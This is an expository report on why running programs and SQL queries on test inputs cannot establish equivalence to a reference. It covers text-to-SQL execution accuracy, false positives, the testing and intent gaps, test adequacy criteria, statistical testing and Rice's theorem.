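# Undecidable equivalence and the limits of checking programs and SQL queries by running them

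## What is judged when a program or query is checked by running it?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write programs and database queries. A query is a short piece of code that fetches an answer from stored data. People usually check such code by running it. For a program, a tester chooses some inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For a query, the input is a whole database, and the tester compares the result with that of another query that someone has already accepted as correct. In this report, execution-based verification means either procedure. Programmers have long tested their own code this way, and research groups rely on it to score AI systems because a computer can compare the results without human supervision.

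The candidate is the code being judged, and the reference is the program or query that serves as the standard. A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate, whether by running code, searching for differences, or using a mathematical proof. A verifier that runs code checks only whether the candidate and the reference agree on the chosen inputs. People usually also want to know whether the two would agree on every input, and whether the candidate does what the person who asked for it intended.

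### Programs, databases and queries

A program takes an input and either stops with an output or runs forever. It therefore computes a partial function from inputs to outputs, meaning a function that may have no value on some inputs (here, those on which the program never stops). Two programs are equivalent if they stop on exactly the same inputs and give the same output on each of them, however much their text and speed differ. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop is equivalent to one that computes n(n+1)/2 in a single step.

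A relational database keeps its data in tables. The schema lists the tables and the columns of each, for instance a table *orders* with the columns *order_id* and *customer*, and holds no data itself. Filling the tables with rows gives a database instance, or simply a database, which *Database Theory* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) defines as an assignment of a finite set of rows to each table name in the schema. Each instance is finite, but the number of rows has no upper limit and the textbook allows infinitely many possible values, so a schema with even one ordinary table has infinitely many instances.

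SQL is the standard language for putting questions to such databases. Like a program, a query is a text that defines a function, and the textbook chapter *Conjunctive Queries* by Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu keeps the text (the query) apart from the function (the query mapping). Two queries are equivalent if their results have the same columns and they return the same result on every instance of the schema. Writing q(D) for the result of running q on the database D:

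$$q_1 \equiv q_2 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad q_1(D) = q_2(D)\ \text{ for every database } D.$$

A single database on which the results differ refutes the equivalence. It is a counterexample database.

Most schemas have integrity constraints, which are rules such as "no two rows have the same order number" or "this column is never empty". *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) defines equivalence over only the databases that obey these rules, rather than over every database. Whether two queries are equivalent can then depend on the constraints.

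### A worked example: how many customers ordered?

Take a shop whose *orders* table has one row per order. The owner asks: how many customers ordered? Two queries look like plausible answers:

- `SELECT COUNT(customer) FROM orders`
- `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders`

Vertica's *COUNT [aggregate]*, a manual page for one commercial database system, defines COUNT of a column as the number of rows in which that column has a value. With the word DISTINCT, each different value counts once. On Monday the table looks like this:

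| order_id | customer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana |
| 2 | Ben |
| 3 | Chloe |

Both queries return 3. On Tuesday Ana comes back:

| order_id | customer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana |
| 2 | Ben |
| 3 | Ana |

Now COUNT(customer) returns 3 and COUNT(DISTINCT customer) returns 2. Tuesday's table is a counterexample database, so the queries are not equivalent, though nobody could have known this from Monday's results alone.

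The two queries agree on exactly those tables in which no customer appears twice. Two rows with the same name are enough to distinguish them, but a million orders from a million different customers are not, and neither are Monday's three rows. If the shop allowed one order per customer and the schema declared the *customer* column unique, no permitted table would contain a repeat and the queries would be equivalent.

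Queries that differ can also return the same result on Tuesday's table. A third query, `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders`, counts all rows, including those with no customer value. It returns 3 on both days, as `COUNT(customer)` does. The two results differ only when a customer value is missing, for example because somebody bought without an account.

Whether two queries are equivalent can depend on whether repeated rows count. The textbook definition of Arenas and colleagues treats a result as a set of rows, which cannot contain the same row twice. SQL normally keeps the copies. If the owner asks on Tuesday for the list of customers, with `SELECT customer FROM orders`, the database returns Ana, Ben and Ana again. Ignoring duplicates is called set semantics. Counting them is called bag semantics, after the term for a collection that may hold the same item several times. `SELECT customer` and `SELECT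 DISTINCT customer` always return the same set, so they are equivalent under set semantics. They are not equivalent under bag semantics, because on Tuesday's table the first returns Ana twice and the second returns Ana once. The two COUNT queries differ under both semantics, because the extra copy makes their counts different.

### How benchmarks keep score

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query over a given database. Each question in a text-to-SQL benchmark comes with a database and a reference query, called the gold query, that a human annotator wrote. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a widely used benchmark of 12,751 pairs of questions and queries over 95 databases.

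The obvious way to score a candidate would be to compare its text with the gold query. This punishes differences that do not matter. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, give the question "which males are older than 18". One query can test the age first and the gender second, another can do it the other way round, and both return the same people from any table. A comparison of strings would mark one of them wrong. So evaluators run both queries and compare what comes back. The resulting measure is execution accuracy, or EX, which Li and colleagues define as

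$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n,\hat V_n), \qquad \mathbb{1}(V,\hat V)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } V=\hat V,\\ 0 & \text{if } V\neq\hat V.\end{cases}$$

Here N is the number of questions, Vₙ is the result of the gold query for question n, and V̂ₙ is the result of the candidate query on the same database. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the two results are identical and 0 otherwise. Execution accuracy (EX) is therefore the share of questions on which the candidate and gold queries return the same result. If three out of four candidates do so, EX is 0.75.

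Each term of that sum compares two functions at a single point. The databases in BIRD hold 549,000 rows on average, but each database is still only one input when testing whether two queries are equivalent.

The equals sign in the formula also depends on a choice about which results count as equal. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) writes out the usual check as a comparison of sets, in which the candidate passes if every row in its result occurs in the gold result and vice versa. Under this rule, a candidate that returns a list of customers with repeats passes against a gold query that returns the list without them, whatever data the tables contain. A better test database would not reveal the difference, because the comparison ignores repeated rows.

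*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) calls execution accuracy the dominant way of evaluating text-to-SQL systems. It also notes that when users type new questions into a working product, there is no gold query to compare with. The measure is therefore limited to benchmarks and training, where someone has prepared reference queries in advance.

Generated code is checked in the same way, with smaller inputs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output. One problem is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, with the example that [1, 2, 3] should become [2, 3, 4]. A candidate program counts as correct if it passes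 all the tests for its problem. The argument for scoring by tests was the same as for queries. Many different programs are functionally equivalent to a reference solution, and no comparison of texts can recognise them all.

Hand-written tests contain the expected outputs for only a few inputs, so they don't specify the right answer for any others. Evaluators who have a complete reference program can run it to get the expected output for other inputs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, do this with many automatically generated inputs. If p is the candidate, r the reference and x₁ to xₘ are the inputs, the candidate passes when p(xᵢ) = r(xᵢ) for every i from 1 to m. Equivalence would require p(x) = r(x) for every possible input x.

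### False positives

A false positive occurs when a verifier accepts a candidate that is not equivalent to the reference. Suppose the gold query for the shop owner's question is COUNT(DISTINCT customer), a model writes COUNT(customer), and the test database holds Monday's orders. Both queries return 3, so the indicator in the formula is 1 and the model gets full credit. Klopfenstein and colleagues found that undetected differences between the candidate and gold queries are common on BIRD.

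Equivalent queries return the same result on every database, so a difference on the test database proves that a candidate is not equivalent to the gold query. This assumes that the queries are deterministic. A query that asks for one top-rated player when two are tied may return either of them. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, arrange the measures in a chain of implications: a candidate identical in text to the gold query is equivalent to it, an equivalent candidate passes on any collection of test databases, and a candidate that passes on a collection passes on each database in it. None of these implications holds in reverse, so matching the text is too strict a test of equivalence and matching one result is too loose. An execution-accuracy score is therefore an upper bound on the share of candidates equivalent to their gold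 queries.

### The testing gap and the intent gap

A false positive is an error relative to the reference, but the shop owner has never seen the reference and just wants to know how many customers ordered. A query that passes the check can therefore still be wrong in two ways. It may differ from the reference on inputs that were not tested (the *testing gap*), and the reference may differ from what the asker meant (the *intent gap*).

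The same example can also show the intent gap. Suppose the annotator carelessly wrote COUNT(customer) as the gold query. If a model produces the same query, it is equivalent to the reference, and the two return the same result on every database. But the owner wanted to know how many people came, and on Tuesday's data the query returns 3 when the answer is 2. If a model instead writes COUNT(DISTINCT customer), which is what the owner needed, it fails the check on Tuesday's data and passes on Monday's.

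Almost the same pair of queries occurs in BIRD. A question there asks how many male patients who were tested between 1995 and 1997 and later diagnosed with Behçet disease did not stay in the hospital. The gold query uses COUNT on the patients' identification numbers, while a candidate that Klopfenstein and colleagues examined uses COUNT(DISTINCT …). Both return 2 on the benchmark's database, but a patient with two matching examinations would add two to the gold query's count and one to the candidate's. An automatic search found a database on which the queries return different results. This showed that the queries are not equivalent, but not which one was right. Klopfenstein and colleagues judged the question to be ambiguous, since the gold query suits somebody interested in the hospital's workload and the candidate suits somebody interested in the number of patients.

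A gold query and a candidate query can differ because the question is ambiguous, because the annotator made a mistake, or because the model did. A counterexample database shows that the queries differ but not why, so someone has to go back to the question to find the cause.

Programs have an intent gap too. Liu, Xia and colleagues note that task descriptions in code benchmarks are often vague, for example about whether an input may be negative or how the function should handle errors, so a capable model can read the task differently from the person who wrote the tests. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics* that when a model writes both the program and its tests, passing shows agreement with one interpretation of the task, which may be wrong.

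### What the undecidability theorems concern

The testing gap raises the yes-or-no question of whether two texts, the candidate and the reference, are equivalent. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer, whatever the input. For example, whether one whole number divides another is decidable, because long division always ends and gives the answer.

A problem is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts on every instance where the answer is yes but may run forever where it is no. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Running the program will eventually show that it stops, if it does, but can't show that it never will, because a program that is still running might stop later. No other algorithm can correctly identify every case in which a program runs forever, and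 the halting problem is the best-known undecidable problem.

Equivalence is undecidable in general, both for programs and for SQL queries. Suciu (2018) states the theorem for queries in first-order logic, on which the core of SQL is based, in the lecture slides *Finite Model Theory*. The theorem rules out an algorithm that decides equivalence correctly for every pair of queries, but particular pairs can still be easy to decide. For example, a table with one repeated name is enough to show that the two COUNT queries differ.

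The undecidability results concern only the testing gap, because the theorem does not involve the English question or the person who asked it. An algorithm cannot take what the shop owner meant as input. If someone writes it down precisely enough for an algorithm to use, that text is a new reference, which may also miss what the owner meant. Even an algorithm that decided equivalence perfectly would therefore not narrow the intent gap. The annotator can still ask the owner whether a customer who orders twice should count once.

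## Can any finite set of runs be enough?

Suppose a program has passed every test in a finite set. Pick an input outside the set and change the program so that it gives a different output there and behaves as before everywhere else. The changed program passes the same tests, because none of them touches the change. In symbols, let r be the reference, T the finite set of tested inputs and x₀ an input outside T, and define

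$$p(x)=\begin{cases} r(x)+1 & \text{if } x=x_0,\\ r(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Then p agrees with r on every input in T but is not equivalent to r. Adding x₀ to the tests catches this p, but the enlarged set is still finite, so another program can differ from r on an input that remains untested.

The same trick works for queries. In any finite collection of test databases, some *orders* table is the largest. Say it has 1,000 rows. This query then counts the shop's customers correctly on every test database, and its answer is one too high on any table with more than 1,000 orders:

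`SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) + CASE WHEN COUNT(*) > 1000 THEN 1 ELSE 0 END FROM orders`

The argument doesn't rely on computability theory, but it assumes that the tester cannot rule out the altered program before testing begins. In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) imagines the programmer as an antagonist who knows the tests and adjusts the program to pass them. Most programmers don't do this, and nobody would write the query above by accident.

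Tests can also miss ordinary mistakes. *Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs* (Morell and Hamlet, 1981) gives a program that should return the larger of two numbers, a and b, but returns a if a > b and −a otherwise. It correctly returns 1 on the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and these two tests execute every statement and every path through the code. But on (2, 5) it returns −2 instead of 5.

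### When would passing prove correctness?

Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that suitably chosen tests can show the absence of errors. Their theorem is compatible with Dijkstra's remark because it relies on strong assumptions about how the tester chooses the tests.

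A test criterion is a rule that says which test sets are acceptable, for example "execute every statement at least once". Zhu, Hall and May (1997) explain the two premises in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey of such rules. A criterion is reliable for a program if the program either passes every acceptable test set or fails every one. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some acceptable test set reveals it. When both hold, passing one acceptable test set proves the program correct. If the program had an error, some acceptable set would reveal it, and by reliability the program would fail every acceptable set, including the one it passed.

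The shop shows how demanding this is. Take COUNT(DISTINCT customer) as the reference and COUNT(customer) as the candidate:

- "Use a table in which no customer appears twice" is reliable but not valid, since the candidate always passes.
- "Use any table with three orders" is valid but not reliable. Both Monday's and Tuesday's tables qualify, and only Tuesday's reveals the error.
- "Use a table in which some customer appears twice" is both.

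But the tester has to know how the candidate goes wrong to see that the last rule works. The same rule is not reliable for the query with the 1,000-row condition, which passes on small tables and fails on large ones. Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980, as Zhu and colleagues report, that every criterion is either reliable or valid for any given program, so having just one of these properties is no achievement. If a criterion is not valid, the program contains an error but passes every acceptable set, and these consistent results make the criterion reliable.

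### Sufficient tests exist, but no procedure always finds them

The altered-program argument starts from the tests and then constructs a wrong program that passes them. But for any two programs chosen in advance, there is a test set of at most one input that settles whether they are equivalent. If they differ on some input, that input is enough, and if they are equivalent, no test is needed.

The difficulty is finding it. Zhu and colleagues credit William Howden (1976) with the result that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid for all programs. The result holds even for programs that always halt, as the following proof shows.

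Let M be any program started on a fixed input, and define

$$f_M(t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M \text{ halts within } t \text{ steps},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A computer can evaluate f_M(t) by running M for t steps and checking whether it has stopped, so f_M gives an answer for every t. It is equivalent to the program z, which returns 0 on every input, exactly when M never halts. If M halts after exactly 5,000 steps, f_M returns 0 for every t up to 4,999 and 1 from t = 5,000 on. Testing t = 5,000 alone would reveal the difference from z, but testing every smaller t would not.

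Suppose some procedure could take any two always-halting programs and return a finite set of inputs that settles whether they are equivalent. We could run f_M and z on the inputs it returns for them. Every run would end, and we would know that M never halts if all the outputs agree, and that M halts if any differ. The procedure would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state the general result in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. If a method can generate sufficient tests automatically, then equivalence is decidable, because one can generate the tests, run both programs and compare the outputs. The limit holds even if the procedure can read the full code of both programs. Rice's theorem, in the next section, makes this more general.

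Morell and Hamlet list more modest goals that are impossible for the same reason. For instance, no algorithm can always find a test that executes a given statement in a given program.

### How far out the decisive input can lie

Some finite set of inputs settles equivalence for every pair of always-halting programs of up to, say, 1,000 characters, so the number of tests is not what makes the problem hard. Only finitely many programs are that short, and we can call the number that always halt N. We start with all N in one group. Whenever two programs in the same group are not equivalent, we add an input on which they differ and split the group according to the outputs. There can never be more than N groups, so this stops after at most N − 1 inputs.

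No algorithm can compute how large the inputs in such a set must be. Let B(n) be the smallest whole number such that the inputs from 0 to B(n) separate all inequivalent always-halting programs of length at most n. Suppose some computable function b satisfied b(n) ≥ B(n) for every n. Given any M, we could write out f_M and z, let n be the length of the longer one, compute b(n), and run f_M once, on input b(n). If the result is 1, M halts. If it is 0, f_M is also 0 at every smaller input, because it never goes back from 1 to 0. Then f_M agrees with z on all inputs up to B(n), so the two are equivalent and M never halts. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such b exists.

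So B has no computable upper bound. A tester who checks every input up to a limit computed from the program's length will still accept some wrong programs, whatever formula sets the limit.

### A known reference or a list of alternatives

These proofs allow the two programs to be any programs, but testers often know more about the ones they are comparing. *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (Bergadano and Gunetti, 1996) describes two notions of correctness from a 1982 paper by Budd and Angluin. Under one, a correct program is available, such as the gold query in text-to-SQL, and the tests must determine whether the candidate is equivalent to it.

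Under the other notion, the tester has no reference but believes that at least one of a set of alternatives is correct. A test set is adequate if it separates the candidate from every alternative that is not equivalent to it. A person then checks the candidate's outputs by hand. If they are all correct, the correct alternative gives the same outputs on these tests. An adequate test set would have separated the two if they were not equivalent, so the candidate is equivalent to the correct alternative.

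Suppose the alternatives for the shop are COUNT(\*), COUNT(customer) and COUNT(DISTINCT customer). A table with two orders from Ana, one from Ben and one with no customer value gives 4, 3 and 2. This one small database distinguishes all three queries, and the owner can see from it that two identified customers ordered.

When the list of alternatives is finite, the splitting argument guarantees a finite adequate test set. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, proves that finitely many test points suffice to compare two programs from a known finite set. It also proves that the expected number of points is at most the logarithm of the set's size, so squaring the number of programs only doubles the bound. In the worst case, however, a set of N programs needs N − 1 tests. This happens when the set contains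 the constant 0 and N − 1 programs that each return 1 on a different input and 0 everywhere else, because each of them needs a separate test to distinguish it from the constant.

An adequate test set may not be computable even for a finite list of programs, since f_M and z form a list of two. Bergadano and Gunetti's procedure builds a test set by looking for an alternative that agrees with the candidate on all tests so far, then for an input on which the two differ, which it adds to the tests. If no such input exists, it removes the alternative from the list as equivalent. They prove that the procedure ends with an adequate test set if equivalence is decidable for the programs on the list. If it is not, the search for a differing input may never end, so their implementation stops after a time limit.

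To justify expecting the list to contain a correct program, Budd and colleagues rely on the competent programmer hypothesis, the assumption that a competent programmer's code is either correct or close to code that is. Testers can then concentrate on eliminating small variations of the candidate, called mutants. For some kinds of program, this provably limits the number of tests needed. A decision table, for example, consists of rules, each specifying which of several yes-or-no conditions must hold, must fail or do not matter, and which actions follow. Each mutant replaces one "does not matter" with a yes or a no, so there are at most two mutants per condition in each rule. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules therefore has at most 400 mutants and needs at most one test for each, although the conditions allow 1,048,576 combinations.

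Budd and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that tests which eliminate a decision table's mutants and exercise every rule also distinguish the table from every inequivalent table with the same conditions and actions. One assumption is that no two rules prescribe the same actions. Without it, the guarantee fails. They give two tables that differ on one input but agree on eight others, and those eight are enough to eliminate every mutant of one of the tables.

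### Classes of programs that a few runs settle

Polynomials of bounded degree are a simple infinite class for which finitely many runs suffice. If p and r are polynomials in one variable of degree at most d and agree at d + 1 different points, their difference has degree at most d and at least d + 1 zeros. Only the zero polynomial meets both conditions, so p and r are the same. For example, the formula n(n+1)/2 for the sum from 1 to n has degree 2. If a program is known to compute a polynomial of degree at most 2, three tests are therefore enough to check that it computes this sum, such as n = 0, 1 and 2, with the results 0, 1 and 3.

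The degree bound does all the work here. The polynomial

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}+n(n-1)(n-2)$$

passes the same three tests, and at n = 3 it gives 12 instead of 6. It has degree 3. This is the altered-program argument again, with the alterations restricted to polynomials, and the degree bound is what excludes them.

For finite-state machines, the number of states plays the role of the degree. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its output and next state depend only on its current state and the input. A one-button machine that should always output 0 but first outputs 1 at the thousandth press needs at least 1,000 states, because it has to count the presses. A tester who knows that the machine has at most 50 states can rule out this kind of fault if the first 50 presses all output 0.

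Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, turns this idea into a method. The tester has a design with n states and wants to know whether it is equivalent to the correct machine, which has at most m states. The tester chooses input sequences that take the design to each of its states and through each of its transitions, then follows each sequence with further inputs that distinguish any two states by their outputs. If m is larger than n, the tester also inserts every possible sequence of up to m − n inputs between these two parts. Chow proves that the design and the correct machine are equivalent if they have the same input alphabet, contain no redundant or unreachable states, and produce the same outputs on all the resulting sequences.

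Chow applied the method by hand to a graphics command language with 7 states and 18 inputs, assuming that the correct machine had no more states than the design. This took about 400 sequences, averaging four inputs each, and revealed eight errors. Allowing for two more states could multiply the number of sequences by up to 1 + 18 + 18² = 343. Chow acknowledges that the bound m is a human estimate, and the guarantee doesn't hold if m is too low.

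Every real computer has finite memory and is in that sense a finite-state machine, but this gives no usable bound. Even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

Other classes need even fewer tests. Budd and colleagues consider LISP programs that only take lists apart and reassemble the pieces. If all the elements of the input list are different, the output shows where each piece came from. Any one such input on which the program is defined distinguishes it from every inequivalent program in the class, as long as the programs do no needless taking apart and rejoining. Morell and Hamlet report a result by Tsichritzis (1970) for programs that copy numbers, set them to zero, add one and repeat such steps in loops that are not nested. An algorithm can compute a sufficient test set from such a program. A few small databases are also enough to settle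 equivalence for some restricted classes of SQL queries.

### What random tests can guarantee

Testers can estimate how often a program fails without knowing its structure. Suppose it gives a wrong output with probability p on an input drawn at random from those it will receive in use. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is just under 0.05 for p = 0.001 and n = 3,000. A program that fails on at least one input in a thousand would therefore pass 3,000 random tests less than 5% of the time, so passing them all bounds the failure rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives about 3,000 failure-free runs for 95% confidence and 4,600 for 99%. Lowering the bound tenfold requires about ten times as many runs.

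By this measure, the usual checks of generated code are very weak. A HumanEval problem has about eight tests on average, and passing all eight rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 31%. A single pass, as in execution accuracy, rules out only rates above 95%. Even these figures overstate what the benchmarks show, since their test inputs are not a random sample from real use.

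*Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a utility company that wanted to show that the software for shutting down a nuclear reactor failed on fewer than one demand in a thousand. The company had a simulator whose demands were statistically representative of real ones, and the parties agreed on a test of 5,000 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, 4,603 would have been enough. Littlewood and Wright warn against restarting the same test after every failure, because even unrepaired software will eventually pass. In their Bayesian version of the test, software that fails on the 1,000th demand must complete 5,635 more after the repair, compared with 4,602 at the outset.

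The guarantee holds only if future inputs follow the same distribution as the tests. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the records but does occur in the new application, the software will fail there, however long it ran without failure before. For queries, the tester would need a distribution over whole databases. If a shop allowed one order per customer per day, COUNT(customer) would pass on 3,000 daily tables and start to fail as soon as the shop dropped the rule. Hamlet doubts that a suitable distribution exists for many large programs, and notes that uniformly random data look nothing like real payroll files or radar signals.

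Even with perfect sampling, testing can establish only a low failure rate, not equivalence. A program that is wrong on one input in a billion will almost certainly pass 3,000 tests, though a failure rate that low is good enough for many purposes.

### Where the missing assumption comes from

*A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) observes that finitely many results can support a conclusion about infinitely many inputs only with a prior hypothesis that itself covers infinitely many inputs. *Testing Against Formal Specifications* (Bernot, 1991) makes the hypothesis an explicit part of every test and requires that the hypothesis and the success of the tests together be equivalent to correctness. Stronger hypotheses allow smaller test sets, ranging from every possible input, if the tester assumes almost nothing, to no inputs at all, if the tester assumes that the program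 is correct.

A bound on the degree or the number of states, a list that contains a correct program, and an unchanged distribution of inputs are assumptions between these extremes. Running the candidate can't establish any of them. For example, a thousand outputs that fit a polynomial of degree 2 also fit one of degree 1,000, so the tester has to get the bound from somewhere else, such as the way the program is written.

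## Does reading the source code remove the limit?

For many programs, a verifier that analyses the source code has a large advantage over one that only runs it. Anyone who reads the query with the 1,000-row condition can see the fault, for example, although no test on a smaller table reveals it. But Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it computes a given function.

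### Rice's theorem

Some properties of a program depend on how it is written, for example whether it contains a loop or has fewer than 1,000 characters. An algorithm can decide both by inspecting the text. Other properties, called semantic properties, depend only on the function the program computes, for example whether it returns 0 on input 7. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defines a property as semantic if, whenever a program has it, every equivalent program has it too. Containing a loop is not a semantic property, because a program that uses a loop to add the numbers from 1 to n is equivalent to one that computes n(n+1)/2 without a loop.

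A property is trivial if every program has it or no program does. Rice's theorem is then short:

> Every nontrivial semantic property of programs is undecidable.

If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can read the text of any given program and always halt with the right answer about whether it has the property. This result, Rice's theorem, applies to general-purpose languages, in which one can write a program for every computable function. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved it for properties of the set of numbers that a program outputs. The theorem is now usually stated for properties of the function that a program computes.

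"Equivalent to the reference r" is a semantic property by definition, and it is nontrivial because r has it and some other programs don't. The theorem therefore applies to each reference separately, which is a stronger result than saying that no algorithm decides equivalence for all pairs of programs. Even a checker that an expert writes for a single task, such as adding one to every number in a list, must give a wrong answer, or no answer, on some candidate program.

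### The proof

Suppose a checker C could decide whether any given program is equivalent to a fixed reference r, which halts on every input. Let M be any program started on a fixed input. We can then find out whether M halts:

1. Write a new program h that, on input x, first runs M and ignores its result, then computes r(x) and returns it.
2. If M halts, h always reaches its second part and returns r(x), so it is equivalent to r. If M never halts, h returns nothing on any input, so it is not equivalent to r.
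3. Give the text of h to C. A yes means that M halts, and a no means that it never does.

Writing out h is a mechanical step that always finishes, and C always halts by assumption. Nobody has to run h, which might never halt. C would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

The same proof works for any nontrivial semantic property. If a program that never halts on any input lacks the property, we can replace r with some program b that has it. Then h is equivalent to b if M halts and to the never-halting program otherwise, so h has the property exactly when M halts. If the never-halting program has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property, which is decidable whenever the original is.

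*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) proves the theorem from a different undecidable problem, whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. It builds two programs from each equation. A decider's answers for the two programs would differ if the equation has a solution and match if it has none. The proof assistant Rocq, which verifies each step of a formal proof, has checked the argument.

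### What a search can confirm

A tester can compare two programs that always halt by running both on 0, 1, 2 and so on. If their outputs differ on any input, the tester will eventually find one, so inequivalence is semi-decidable for such programs.

No procedure can confirm equivalence for every pair of equivalent always-halting programs. If one existed, we could alternate its steps with those of the search for an input on which the programs differ. Either the procedure or the search would eventually halt, so equivalence would be decidable. The program f_M from the previous section, which returns 1 once M has halted, shows that equivalence is undecidable.

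If the candidate may run forever, even the search for differences is unreliable, because a candidate that has not finished might still return the right output. No algorithm can confirm every difference from r. The program h differs from r exactly when M never halts, so such an algorithm could confirm every case in which a program runs forever, which is impossible.

Equivalence is not semi-decidable here either. Define

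$$g_M(x)=\begin{cases} r(x) & \text{if } M \text{ has not halted within } x \text{ steps},\\ r(x)+1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This program is equivalent to r exactly when M never halts, so an algorithm that confirmed every equivalence with r would lead to the same contradiction. Among programs that may run forever, neither equivalence nor inequivalence to r is semi-decidable. A reference that never halts on any input is an exception. Inequivalence to it is semi-decidable because any output from the candidate is a difference, and running the candidate on many inputs in parallel will find one if there is one.

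Rice proved that equivalence is not semi-decidable even under a looser comparison, where the candidate only has to produce the same set of numbers as the reference, in any order and on any inputs. This is true for every such set.

### Why every sound proof system misses some equivalences

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the proof by induction does for the formula n(n+1)/2. A proof system consists of rules for writing proofs and an algorithm that checks whether a text is a valid proof. It is sound if it proves only true equivalences and complete if it proves every true equivalence.

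No proof system for equivalence in a general-purpose language is both sound and complete. An algorithm can check every possible text in order of length, so it will eventually find any proof that exists. The statements that a system can prove are therefore semi-decidable. Moschovakis (2010) uses this standard fact in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* to derive Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A sound and complete system would make equivalence semi-decidable, which is impossible even for programs that always halt.

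For any particular sound system S, one can write down an equivalence that it misses. The construction uses the theorem in Moschovakis's title, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938. It allows a programmer to write a program that computes with its own text. Let r be a reference that always halts, and let q be the program

$$q(x)=\begin{cases} r(x)+1 & \text{if one of the first } x \text{ texts is a proof in } S \text{ that } q\equiv r,\\ r(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

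Checking x texts takes finitely many steps, so q always halts. If S had a proof that q is equivalent to r, q would return the wrong value on every input from some point on, and S would have proved a false statement. Since S is sound, no such proof exists. So q returns r(x) on every input and is equivalent to r.

Anyone who trusts S can follow this reasoning and add the missing equivalence as a new axiom. The enlarged system is also sound, but the same construction yields another program that it fails to certify. The argument applies to any sound verifier, however it analyses the code, so every such verifier fails to certify some correct candidates and can be improved.

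### What the code adds to running

Imagine two verifiers. The first has the text of a program. The second has the same program in a sealed box, and can only choose inputs and observe outputs. The first can do whatever the second can, because it can run the text. Logicians worked out in the 1950s when it can do more:

| Programs | Deciding a semantic property | Confirming it whenever it holds |
|---|---|---|
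| May run forever | Text adds nothing (Rice) | Text adds nothing (Rice and Shapiro) |
| Always halt | Text adds nothing (Kreisel, Lacombe, Shoenfield and Ceitin) | Text can help (Friedberg) |

Moschovakis explains in *Recursion and computation* (2019) that, for programs that may run forever, a general method can use a program's text only to compute values of the function it defines.

Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, and independently Ceitin, proved the corresponding theorem for programs that always halt. Suppose an algorithm can read the text of any always-halting program and always correctly decide whether the program has some semantic property. Then for each such program p, one can compute a number k such that every always-halting program that matches p's outputs on inputs 0 to k gets the same verdict. A verifier with only the sealed box could therefore decide the property too. For example,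 "returns 0 on input 7" is decidable this way, with k = 7.

The altered-program argument shows that running a program on finitely many inputs cannot establish that it is equivalent to r. This limit seemed to apply only to testers who don't read the code, but by this theorem it also applies to every code-reading algorithm that has to be right about all always-halting programs.

Richard Friedberg found in 1958 that text can help with confirming a property. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, give a version of the example for programs that return 0 or 1 on each input. Say that such a program has property F in either of two cases:

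- It returns 0 on every input.
- Its first 1 comes after n zeros, and some program shorter than log₂(n) − 1 bits produces outputs that begin with the same n zeros and the 1.

In the second case, the position of the first 1 must have an unusually short description for a number of its size, as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ does.

If a program is a sealed box and returns only zeros, nobody can confirm that it has F, because after any number of zeros the first 1 might still come at a position without a short description. A verifier that has the source code, which is k bits long, can run the program on the first 2ᵏ⁺² inputs. If all the outputs are 0, the program has F, because either it never returns 1 or its first 1 comes after at least 2ᵏ⁺² zeros. In the second case, log₂(n) − 1 is at least k + 1, so the program itself is a short enough description. If a 1 appears earlier, the verifier searches for a shorter program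 that produces the same beginning, and halts if it finds one.

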